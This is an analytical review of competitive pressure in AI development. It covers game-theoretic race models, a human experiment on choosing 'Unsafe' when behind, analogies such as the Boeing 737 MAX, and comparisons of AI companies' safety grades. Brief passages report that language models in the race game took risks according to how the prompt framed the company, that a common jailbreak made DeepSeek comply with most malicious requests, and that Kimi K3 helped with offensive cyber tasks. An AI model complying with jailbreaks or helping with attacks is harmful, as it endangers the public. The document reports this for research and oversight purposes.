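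The follower may have little reason to slow down. If misuse could end its profits, the earlier calculation would apply, and it would slow down alone only if this hazard were above (1 − g)α. But many attacks would hurt the public and leave the company in business, which would make its private reason to slow down even weaker.

A follower with poor safeguards can enable dangerous misuse long before it catches up. The result that followers can safely race applies only to dangers that come from the most capable system.

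### Waiting for someone else to go first

A follower may also prefer to release later. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each deploy an AI system immediately or test it first. Tests miss some unsafe systems, but deployment shows for certain whether a system is safe. The two systems are likely to have similar faults, so a firm that waits can also learn from what happens when its competitor deploys.

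The firms start out identical, so the later one chooses to follow, giving up part of the market in exchange for information.

To see how this works, suppose that both systems are safe or both are unsafe, and that the probability of their being unsafe is 60 per cent. A safe system earns its seller 100 in each of two periods if it has the market to itself. An unsafe one costs 100 in liability. Firms that deploy together share the earnings or the liability equally. If only one firm deploys early and its system is safe, it keeps a larger share of the market after the other firm enters. The table gives a firm's expected profit under two sets of conditions:

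| Firm's choice | Competitor's choice | Early firm keeps 60% of the market; tests catch 80% of unsafe systems | Early firm keeps 90%; tests catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy early | Deploy early | 10 | 10 |
| Deploy early | Wait | 4 | 16 |
| Wait | Deploy early | 16 | 4 |
| Wait | Wait | 9.2 | 14.3 |

When the early firm keeps only 60 per cent, each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Both wait and earn 9.2 each, although they would earn 10 each if both deployed early. When the early firm keeps 90 per cent, each does better by deploying early. Both do so and earn 10 each, although they would earn 14.3 each if both waited.

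Choi and colleagues find three regimes in their main analysis, where deploying early loses money on average in the first period and liability equals the profit from a safe system:

- If the probability of an unsafe system is fairly low, there can be a race to the bottom, in which both firms deploy early although they would earn more by waiting.
- If it is higher, there can be too little early deployment, because each firm hopes to learn from the other or to have the market to itself if the other fails.
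- If it is higher still, neither firm deploys early, and they would make the same choice if they cooperated.

If the early firm keeps 75 per cent of the market, the boundaries are at probabilities of 60 and about 73 per cent. A larger first-mover advantage raises the lower boundary, so the race to the bottom covers more cases. Whether either problem occurs also depends on how good the tests are and how similar the systems are.

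"Too little" here means too little for the firms' combined profits. If an unsafe system would do enormous harm to the public, society may well be better off when both firms wait. Choi and colleagues find that this is true when the harm is large and later benefits don't count for much more than earlier ones.

Fear of missing out can also produce a race. For some parameter values, there are two equilibria, one in which both firms deploy and one in which both wait, and they would earn more if both waited. A firm that would have waited deploys because it expects its competitor to. A follower could set off this race by announcing an early release, even if neither firm wanted to go first.

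Distillation has mixed effects on a follower's incentive to wait. A follower that copies the leader's model is likely to copy some of its faults, so it can learn more from the leader's deployment. But if the leader's system turns out to be safe, the follower's probably is too, so the companies will compete for the same customers, which makes it more valuable to reach the market early. In the race-to-the-bottom regime, Choi and colleagues find that greater similarity makes the race more likely.

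### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

None of this shows how strong the pressure from competitors is compared with a company's other reasons to hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan quantifies the three parts of the incentive to race described earlier. In the model, three identical AI companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three.

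Slowing down can reduce the risk by giving safety research more time. A company accepts another month of delay only if this removes enough hazard, and the amount it requires is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3 per cent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this. The harm that each company's speed does to the other two, which it ignores, adds 0.5 points, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5.

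A common rule that maximised the three companies' joint profits would require only 0.25 per cent, because somebody wins the prize however slowly they all go. The outcomes are very different:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Time to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
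| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first therefore achieves 63 of the 69 percentage points by which a common rule would reduce the probability of catastrophe, or about 91 per cent. If instead each company first has to count all the harm from its own speed while the contest continues, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only about 39 per cent of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is about 65 per cent. In a version where racing carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, that average is 44 per cent.

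These figures don't measure how strongly real companies compete. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would use half their computing power for capability. The 7.5 points are the amount needed to explain that assumed speed after counting the other two parts. If the race took less than about 13 months, no value of κ would fit.

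The companies in Gan's model are identical, so none of them is behind. But we can use his contest formula to calculate how much a company would gain by arriving earlier, at different distances from its competitors. The next table shows the percentage increase in a company's expected payoff if it arrived a month earlier and everything else stayed the same. In the middle column, the prize is worth three times the company's other value, as in Gan's main case. In the last column, the company's other value is zero.

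| Company's position | Company with other value | Company with only the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Level with both competitors | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| One year ahead of both | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| One year behind the leader, level with the third company | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| Three years behind both | 0.6 | 7.3 |

A company that has value apart from the prize loses most of its reason to hurry when it is far behind. A company whose value depends entirely on winning the prize has more reason to hurry the further behind it is, because even a small improvement in its odds is a large proportional gain. The invented companies with high and low enmity differed in the same way. A late entrant's finances may therefore matter more than how many months behind it is.

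A late entrant also affects the companies already in the race. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. These figures assume that adding companies doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given level of research, so the increase comes only from companies racing harder.

If all three companies had to spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety instead of 5, they would put all the rest into capability. Racing harder would cancel only part of the benefit, and the risk would still fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. For the same reason, Gan expects a safety agreement that doesn't limit speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, to leave the race as fast as before.

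Complete openness would do much more. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in the model they would slow down as much as under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out. Gan also takes the danger to be AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. If the danger were misuse, the conclusion would change, because published findings would help careless developers as well as careful ones.

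The models in this table and in the earlier sections disagree about followers mainly because they make different assumptions about the race:

| Model | What the follower does | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Quits, unless it has a way to overtake | Two firms doing research to the end would both lose money |
| Liu | Gambles, then quits if the gap grows too wide | Staying in costs money, and only the player ahead can win |
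| Armstrong and colleagues | Takes fewer precautions than the leader and pushes the leader to take fewer too | Each team chooses its safety level once, and only the winner's system matters |
| Jensen and colleagues | May cut safety when the leader gets cheaper computing power | Either company can cause a disaster, and more capable systems aren't much harder to make safe |
| Polborn | Matches the least careful player | The least restrained product determines the risk |
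| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Waits if it is weak or only moderately hostile; otherwise gambles until it catches up | Catching up brings knowledge of how to deploy safely |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Races until it is level, then may pace | Only the most capable system creates risk |
| Choi and colleagues | Waits and learns, or deploys early to protect its market share | Early deployment reveals whether a system is safe |
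| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Has no follower; identical companies race harder as more join | Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize |

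## Experiments and contests: what people do when they fall behind

Experiments can test some of these models' assumptions on people, but only one has been built directly around an AI race. Other evidence comes from a larger body of research on athletes, fund managers and scientists who compete for a prize, and from the history of the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in response to a competitor.

### The game behind the experiment

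The experiment takes its rules from *To regulate or not*, the model in which ignoring safety is the only way to go faster. Two developers each need W rounds of safe work to finish. In each round a developer chooses Safe or Unsafe, and Unsafe moves it forward s times as fast. The first to finish wins a prize B. A developer that always chooses Unsafe has a probability p_r of a setback in which it loses everything it has earned. One that chooses Unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

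When the prize is much larger than what the developers earn along the way, their choice is easy to analyse. Two safe developers share the prize after W rounds, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p_r. Both are better off being safe if

p_r > 1 − 1/s

With s = 1.5, that means a setback probability above 33 per cent. But the developers in this model copy whichever strategy earns more, and an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Safety has the edge only if it earns more against an even mixture of safe and unsafe opponents, which requires

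p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

or about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers drift towards Unsafe although they would all earn more by being safe.

A developer in this model always chooses Safe, always chooses Unsafe, or starts with Safe and then copies its opponent's last choice. None of these strategies depends on whether the developer is behind, so a copier returns to Safe when its opponent does, however far behind it is.

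*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models players who differ only in how many competitors they have. A few highly connected players, called hubs, race against many others, while most race against only a few. When the prize is close, hubs tend to choose Safe, and forcing the best-connected hubs to be safe makes many of the other players safer. The effect arises because hubs add up their earnings from many races, and it nearly disappears when each player's earnings are divided by its number of competitors.

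A hub might resemble a company like Google that competes in many markets, but every player here has the same two speeds, so we can learn little about late entrants from the result.

### Playing the race for money

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the 2020 model, recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. They paired participants at random and asked each to run a company in a technological race. Participants could choose Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 units more per round, whatever the opponent did.

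Each race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after every round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Winners, but not losers, risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han set a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent for each pair and multiplied it by the player's share of Unsafe choices. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of a setback.

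Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. The first was that people facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent would choose Safe more often than people facing 60 per cent. The second was that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe.

Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56.4 per cent of the time at the 90 per cent maximum and 55.8 per cent at the 60 per cent maximum. The researchers later added a 10 per cent group because the first results had not matched their model, and that group chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time. Participants' attitude to risk made no detectable difference.

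The finding about falling behind comes from exploratory analyses run after the experiment. Such analyses are a normal way to find new ideas, but anyone who runs enough of them will find some patterns that are due to chance. Confirming this finding would take a new experiment, with the prediction made in advance.

### How position changed the odds

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. It estimates how circumstances change the odds of choosing Unsafe, which are the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it. A coefficient β multiplies those odds by e^β.

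The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last choice was Unsafe (coefficient 0.607). Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so 65 per cent of the time. Each step ahead cuts the odds by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296), so the same person would choose Unsafe 43 per cent of the time when one step ahead and 57 per cent when one step behind. At half a step behind, the smallest possible gap, the figure would be about 54 per cent.

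The figures for position apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The analysis also includes interactions, which let the effect of position depend on what the players have just done. The most important is a coefficient of +0.466 for participants whose own last choice was Unsafe. Adding up the relevant coefficients gives the effect in each case:

| Choices in the previous round | Coefficient per step ahead | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
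|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| Participant Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
| Participant Unsafe, opponent Safe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

The last three sums may not differ from zero, since the published coefficients don't give margins of error for them. But the direction changes among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again than those who were behind. Participants chose Unsafe about 58 per cent of the time, so this pattern probably applies to more than half of the decisions.

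Without the interactions, the analysis estimates a single effect of position for all players, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Neither version of that estimate is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

### Why winners took more risks than losers

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the data from the experiment and found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. That seems to contradict the title of the original paper, but it follows from the rules. After T rounds, a player who has chosen Unsafe n times has moved

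T + 0.5 × n

steps. Both players have had the same number of rounds, so the one with more Unsafe choices is always ahead. A lead of one step means exactly two more Unsafe choices than the opponent.

This makes the effect of position hard to measure. People who are inclined to choose Unsafe get ahead and then keep choosing it, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. The researchers partly allow for this by including each participant's first choice as a rough sign of that inclination. The coefficient is −0.296 and just reaches significance (p = 0.048) when the first choice is included, but is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113) when it is left out.

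Participants who were behind had also, by definition, faced an opponent who chose Unsafe more often than they did. They may have been responding to those earlier choices rather than to the gap itself, since the analysis accounts for the opponent's choice only in the previous round. An experiment could separate the two by randomly giving one player in each pair a head start. Here both players always started level, so there were no late entrants either.

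### Does the title hold up?

The paper's title is too strong. "Drives" implies a cause, but Fernández Domingos and Han describe the coefficients as associations. The effect of position is also not statistically significant in the type of analysis they had registered in advance (p = 0.064).

The evidence is better for the influence of the opponent's last choice. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict people's choices, the opponent's last choice accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight and the gap between the players for 14 per cent. The result is weaker in the registered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline. In that analysis, an Unsafe choice by the opponent raises the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.057). The program also predicted only slightly better than chance, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

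Being ahead or behind may matter for people who have played safe until then, and the experiment gives good reason to test this directly. But if people are more inclined to match their opponent than to react to their position, a careless follower could affect an AI race mainly by making the leader careless too.

The payoffs also give followers a reason besides catching up to choose Unsafe. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a follower who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 units per round at no risk. Finishing slightly behind can even be better than winning. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and a race lasts nine rounds. One player always chooses Unsafe, and the other chooses Safe once and then always Unsafe. The first wins 118.4 units but has a 90 per cent chance of losing them, so the expected value is 11.8. The second finishes half a step behind and keeps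 16.6 for certain.

A real follower has no such protection, because its models can cause accidents whether or not it ever takes the lead.

The experiment also can't show how people behave when an accident would hurt competitors or the public, because a player whose gamble fails loses a few pounds and nobody else loses anything. *To regulate or not* finds that spreading a setback among the racers doesn't change its results when the prize is close, but its simulated players copy successful strategies without taking harm to others into account.

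Finally, participants had no safe way to speed up, such as buying more computing power.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, also had seven language models play the game, with 60 players from each model. Over the first five rounds, the human participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average at 54 per cent, but it responded to the race differently from people.

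In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent when it was last. That looks like the behaviour in the human paper's title. But when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, the model chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time in the lead and 50 per cent in last place. Pham and colleagues think the reversal probably occurs because choosing Unsafe more often puts players in front. For GPT-5.4-nano, rank made little difference under any description of the executive.

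It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a detailed check, Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that was not one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. When the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the model's behaviour depended on which letter stood for which choice.

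The instructions affected the models' choices more than anything in the race did. Across the models tested for this, changing the executive's described attitude from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. We can't learn from this how a company's managers would act. But if a company used a model to advise it on when to release a product, the advice might depend heavily on how its staff described the company.

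### Weightlifters just behind the leaders

In most contests, observers see only the result, so they cannot easily tell a risky decision from a bad performance. Weightlifting is an exception because competitors announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, which lets researchers measure the risk separately from the outcome. A heavier weight improves the athlete's ranking more if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail.

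Genakos and Pagliero, in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), studied professional athletes competing for large rewards. Athletes just behind the leaders took greater risks, but those far behind did not. According to the working-paper version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, risk-taking rose from first place to sixth, then fell towards the bottom of the ranking. Athletes also did worse than expected when they were close to the top.

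This is close to what the theory of gambling followers predicts for a player who can still catch up. A lifter in fifth place may win a medal with one exceptional lift, while a lifter in fifteenth place probably can't and has more reason to protect a respectable result. For AI, this suggests that companies just behind the leader deserve more attention than those furthest behind.

Genakos, writing for the World Economic Forum (2017), compares these athletes to a drug company that explores riskier projects when it is behind in a patent race. The comparison works well for research bets, such as an unproven method of training AI models, but less well for skipped safety tests, because a failed lift hurts only the athlete's own result and everyone in the hall can see the chosen weight.

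Not every contest shows this pattern. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examines professional teams that began a two-stage contest from unequal positions. Theory predicted that leaders would try harder and might sabotage their opponents, and that teams behind would take more risks in the final stage because they had nothing to lose. The data supported none of these predictions. Teams may differ from individual athletes because several people have to agree to a gamble, and a company is more like a team in that respect.

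### Fund managers in the second half of the year

Fund managers compete on annual rankings. Investors put a lot of new money into the year's best funds but withdraw less from the worst, and managers' fees rise with fund size. A manager who is behind in the summer therefore stands to gain more from good luck in the autumn than they would lose from bad luck.

Brown, Harlow and Starks tested whether managers act on this in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), using 334 American growth funds from 1976 to 1991. For each fund they calculated

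(variability of monthly returns late in the year) / (variability of monthly returns earlier in the year)

A ratio above 1 means the fund became riskier. Funds that were behind at mid-year tended to increase their risk more than funds that were ahead.

Later work made the result less certain. Dividing the year after June leaves only six monthly returns in each half, too few to measure risk precisely. Busse (2001) used daily returns and found no such difference between mid-year losers and winners. He attributed the earlier result largely to a bias in the monthly estimates. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that mid-year losers reduced their risk relative to winners when dismissal was the main concern, as in falling markets, and increased it when jobs were safer and bonuses mattered more.

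That last finding may be the most useful for AI, because it shows that people in the same position can behave in opposite ways. A follower whose investors would abandon it after a serious accident resembles a manager who fears dismissal. A follower that will run out of money without an impressive release has less to lose. But fund managers take risks with other people's savings under rules that investors have accepted, and taking more investment risk isn't the same as neglecting a safety check.

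### Scientists who hurry to publish first

Unlike these contests, structural biology has a direct trade-off between speed and careful work. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, but a team that takes more time can usually produce a better one.

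The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied these deposits in *Race to the Bottom*. They used what scientists knew beforehand to estimate how important each structure was likely to be. The more promising structures attracted more competing teams, and those teams finished faster and produced lower-quality work. Difficult proteins might explain some of the lower quality, so Hill and Stein also looked at scientists in large publicly funded consortia, who had less need to publish first. The link between promise and lower quality was weaker among these scientists, as one would expect if haste was part of the cause.

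In this field, competition makes experts cut the quality of their work, even though the archive makes that quality visible. The study doesn't compare teams that are ahead with teams that are behind, and teams often can't tell whether they are ahead. It is good evidence that a race puts pressure on everyone in it, but not that followers feel more pressure than leaders.

Hill and Stein's *Scooped!* measures how losing a race to publish first affects research teams. The losing teams were 2.5 per cent less likely to publish and 18 per cent less likely to appear in a leading journal, and they received 20 per cent fewer citations. They still got about 45 per cent of the total citations for the two papers. In a survey, structural biologists expected considerably larger losses.

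People can therefore rush because they overestimate the value of being first. AI companies could easily make the same mistake. Lower-quality protein structures do much less harm than a dangerous AI system would, and other scientists can correct them later.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular aircraft with new engines that used considerably less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace its 737. In July 2011, American Airlines, a major Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus jets. The next month, Boeing launched the 737 MAX, which also put new engines on an existing design and would be ready much sooner than a new aircraft.

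The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. After faulty readings, it repeatedly forced down the noses of two aircraft, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

In its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure named production pressure from competition with the A320neo as one of five main themes. According to the committee, Boeing cut thousands of hours of planned testing and simulator work to save money. In one simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee accused Boeing of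 concealing the session's result.

Part of the pressure on Boeing had little to do with speed. Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. Boeing would therefore have had a reason to play down MCAS even with another year to work on the aircraft. An AI company in a similar position might promise customers that a new model will work with their existing systems, then resist safeguards that would break that promise.

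The Boeing case is closer to the concern about AI followers than any of the contests. Boeing fell behind on an important product, chose the quicker response and reduced its testing, and most of the victims had no part in the decision. There is also documentary evidence that the competitor influenced Boeing, which a bad safety record alone wouldn't provide. Boeing was also heavily regulated. US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and the crisis cost the company more than $20 billion. The prospect of such a loss evidently did not stop it, perhaps because its managers thought an accident very unlikely.

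But the committee investigated Boeing because two aircraft had crashed, so we can't tell from this case how often followers behave like this. The committee also blamed flawed assumptions about pilots, the culture at Boeing and weak oversight by the regulator. Some of these problems might have caused trouble even without competition from Airbus.

A few years earlier, Airbus had been the one behind. In 2004 it responded to Boeing's new 787 with a modified version of its older A330. Airlines said this wasn't good enough, so Airbus started again with a largely new design, the A350, which entered service in 2015, more than three years after the 787. Pressure from customers made Airbus slow down. They could judge an aircraft's cabin and fuel consumption for themselves, but 737 customers had no comparable way to judge how MCAS would respond to a faulty sensor.

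## Comparing safety practices across AI companies

Comparing the main AI developers at a single date avoids a weakness of the Boeing case, because the companies aren't chosen for having had accidents. If being late or behind leads companies to do less safety work, late entrants and companies that are behind should tend to score worse on safety. They mostly do, but several factors besides competition could also explain this.

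### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. The July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from whether a company tests its models' ability to help with biological weapons to whether it protects whistleblowers.

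The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. One of them, Robert Trager, co-wrote several of the race models described earlier. Grades convert to points on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

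The reviewers graded against absolute standards, so a company with a weak model had to do as much as a company with a very powerful one to earn the same grade. The institute chose companies partly by their models' position on a public leaderboard in April and partly to cover North America, Europe and Asia. The index omits Moonshot and Microsoft, so it does not cover all late entrants.

### Entry date, capability and safety

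This table sets the safety scores beside each developer's starting year and its capability score from Artificial Analysis in November 2026:

| Developer | Began | Capability score | Capability rank | Safety score | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 65 | 1 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 60–65 | 2 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 60 | 3 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 2023 (Llama) | 50 | 4 | 1.32 | D+ |
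| Z.ai | 2019 | 32 | 8 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba | 2023 (Qwen) | 43 | 5 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 2023 | 35 | 6 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 33 | 7 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 2023 | 26 | 9 | 0.33 | F |

The nine companies rank in nearly the same order on safety as on capability. The rank correlation between the two is 0.90, where 1 means the orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation between safety and an early start is 0.71, so current capability predicts a company's safety score better than its entry date does, at least among these nine.

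The capability scores are about five months newer than the safety evidence, which matters most for Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Using capability scores from the summer might well move Z.ai up and make the capability and safety rankings even more alike.

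The three companies with an F all started in 2023 and are the youngest of the nine. If grades had nothing to do with age, the chance of all three Fs going to these companies would be 1 in 84, or about 1 per cent. But Meta and Alibaba also began their current model families in 2023. If we count them as late entrants too, the chance of all three Fs falling within that group of five rises to 10 in 84, or about 12 per cent. Neither figure is a proper test, because we chose to calculate both after seeing the grades.

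Anthropic is the next youngest company and has the best score. It published its first safety framework (rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and how to respond) in September 2023, when it was less than three years old. By June 2026 DeepSeek and Mistral were slightly older than Anthropic had been then, but neither had published one, so youth alone doesn't explain their grades.

### Where the gap is widest

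Converting the published domain grades back into points shows where the three leading companies differ most from the other six:

| Domain | Average of top three | Average of other six | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.30 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| Information sharing | 2.90 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Governance and accountability | 2.23 | 0.33 | 1.90 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.33 | 0.68 | 1.65 |
| Current harms | 2.23 | 0.80 | 1.43 |
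| Existential safety | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 |

The gap between the top three companies and the six lower-scoring ones is small in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, because all of them score poorly. The top three have at most a D+, and the other six have an F.

The gap is widest in risk assessment, the domain most relevant to whether followers skip tests. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic described trials in which nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tested how useful the model was for making weapons. Meta reported that Muse Spark reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats before safeguards, and fell to "moderate or lower" after them. xAI compared Grok 4.1 with human experts and other models on biological and cyber tests, but did not state the model's resulting risk level.

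The institute found no published biological or cyber risk tests for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic uses the same test to assess cyber risk, but Z.ai presented its result as a measure of capability, so the institute did not treat it as risk assessment. A follower may therefore have done some of the measurement a safety test requires without considering what the result means for safety.

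The current harms domain relies more on measured behaviour. It covers four sets of safety benchmarks, along with incidents, privacy and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba both received a C−, only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results better than expected, but thought passing such benchmarks showed little more than basic functionality. xAI received an F, largely because people used Grok to generate sexual images of real people, including minors.

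### What changed in seven months

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December. Eight reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators, and six of those reviewers also worked on the July edition.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
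| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Only 0.07 points had separated the two in December, so small changes could reorder them. Meta would have come fourth in July even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the companies just above it all fell.

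xAI answered the survey in 2025 but not in 2026, while Meta did the reverse. Some of the change in their ratings may therefore reflect how much each company told the institute. But DeepSeek, which answered in neither year, fell slightly more than xAI. Its fall must have another cause, perhaps stricter reviewers, new indicators or the missing risk tests for its new model.

The top three companies' scores hardly changed, so the gap between leaders and followers grew. We would expect this if followers were cutting back on safety under pressure, but also if reviewers had become less willing to give credit for good intentions, since the leaders had more documented practices to be judged on.

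### Tests of the models themselves

A company that discloses little about its safety practices can score lower on documents. Outside tests are a useful check on the index because they measure how a model responds to dangerous requests, which doesn't depend on what the company discloses.

CAISI, part of the standards institute NIST, reported on several DeepSeek models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes them as behind US models in performance, cost and security. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models tested.

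Poor disclosure can't account for such a large difference, but the difference doesn't show why DeepSeek built weaker safeguards. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which restricts chip sales to China, so it is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese companies. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

Some Chinese followers did less badly than others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and that its results on safeguards and security were mixed. In April, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's September 2025 safeguard results came from older DeepSeek models, so they don't show whether the follower further behind has the weaker safeguards.

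Moonshot, which the index leaves out, is another follower close to the frontier. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when released in November 2025. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute later tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model was well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with them.

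In December 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported a wider comparison, which found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models did worst, and they are also several months behind the best closed models. Their low scores are therefore consistent both with followers neglecting safety and with open models being harder to safeguard.

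### Gaps in the leaders' own testing

The leading companies also leave out tests or run them late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work after its staff were already using the model widely. Google DeepMind made minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests. The institute also found that no company had run a human uplift trial for the model the institute graded. Such a trial measures whether people with access to a model become better at causing harm than people without it.

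The best-documented example from 2026 is GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI released it on 5 March together with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but published a system card only for Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author pointed this out in *The current SOTA [state of the art] model was released without safety evals* (2026). They argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best available model for several kinds of work that matter for catastrophic risk, including biological research. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 83.3 per cent, compared with 77.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

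They had noticed the problem by accident. One of them meant to test GPT-5.2 Thinking on biology questions but ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead, which cost $6,000 and produced surprisingly good results. They then looked for OpenAI's own safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro and found no system card for that version either.

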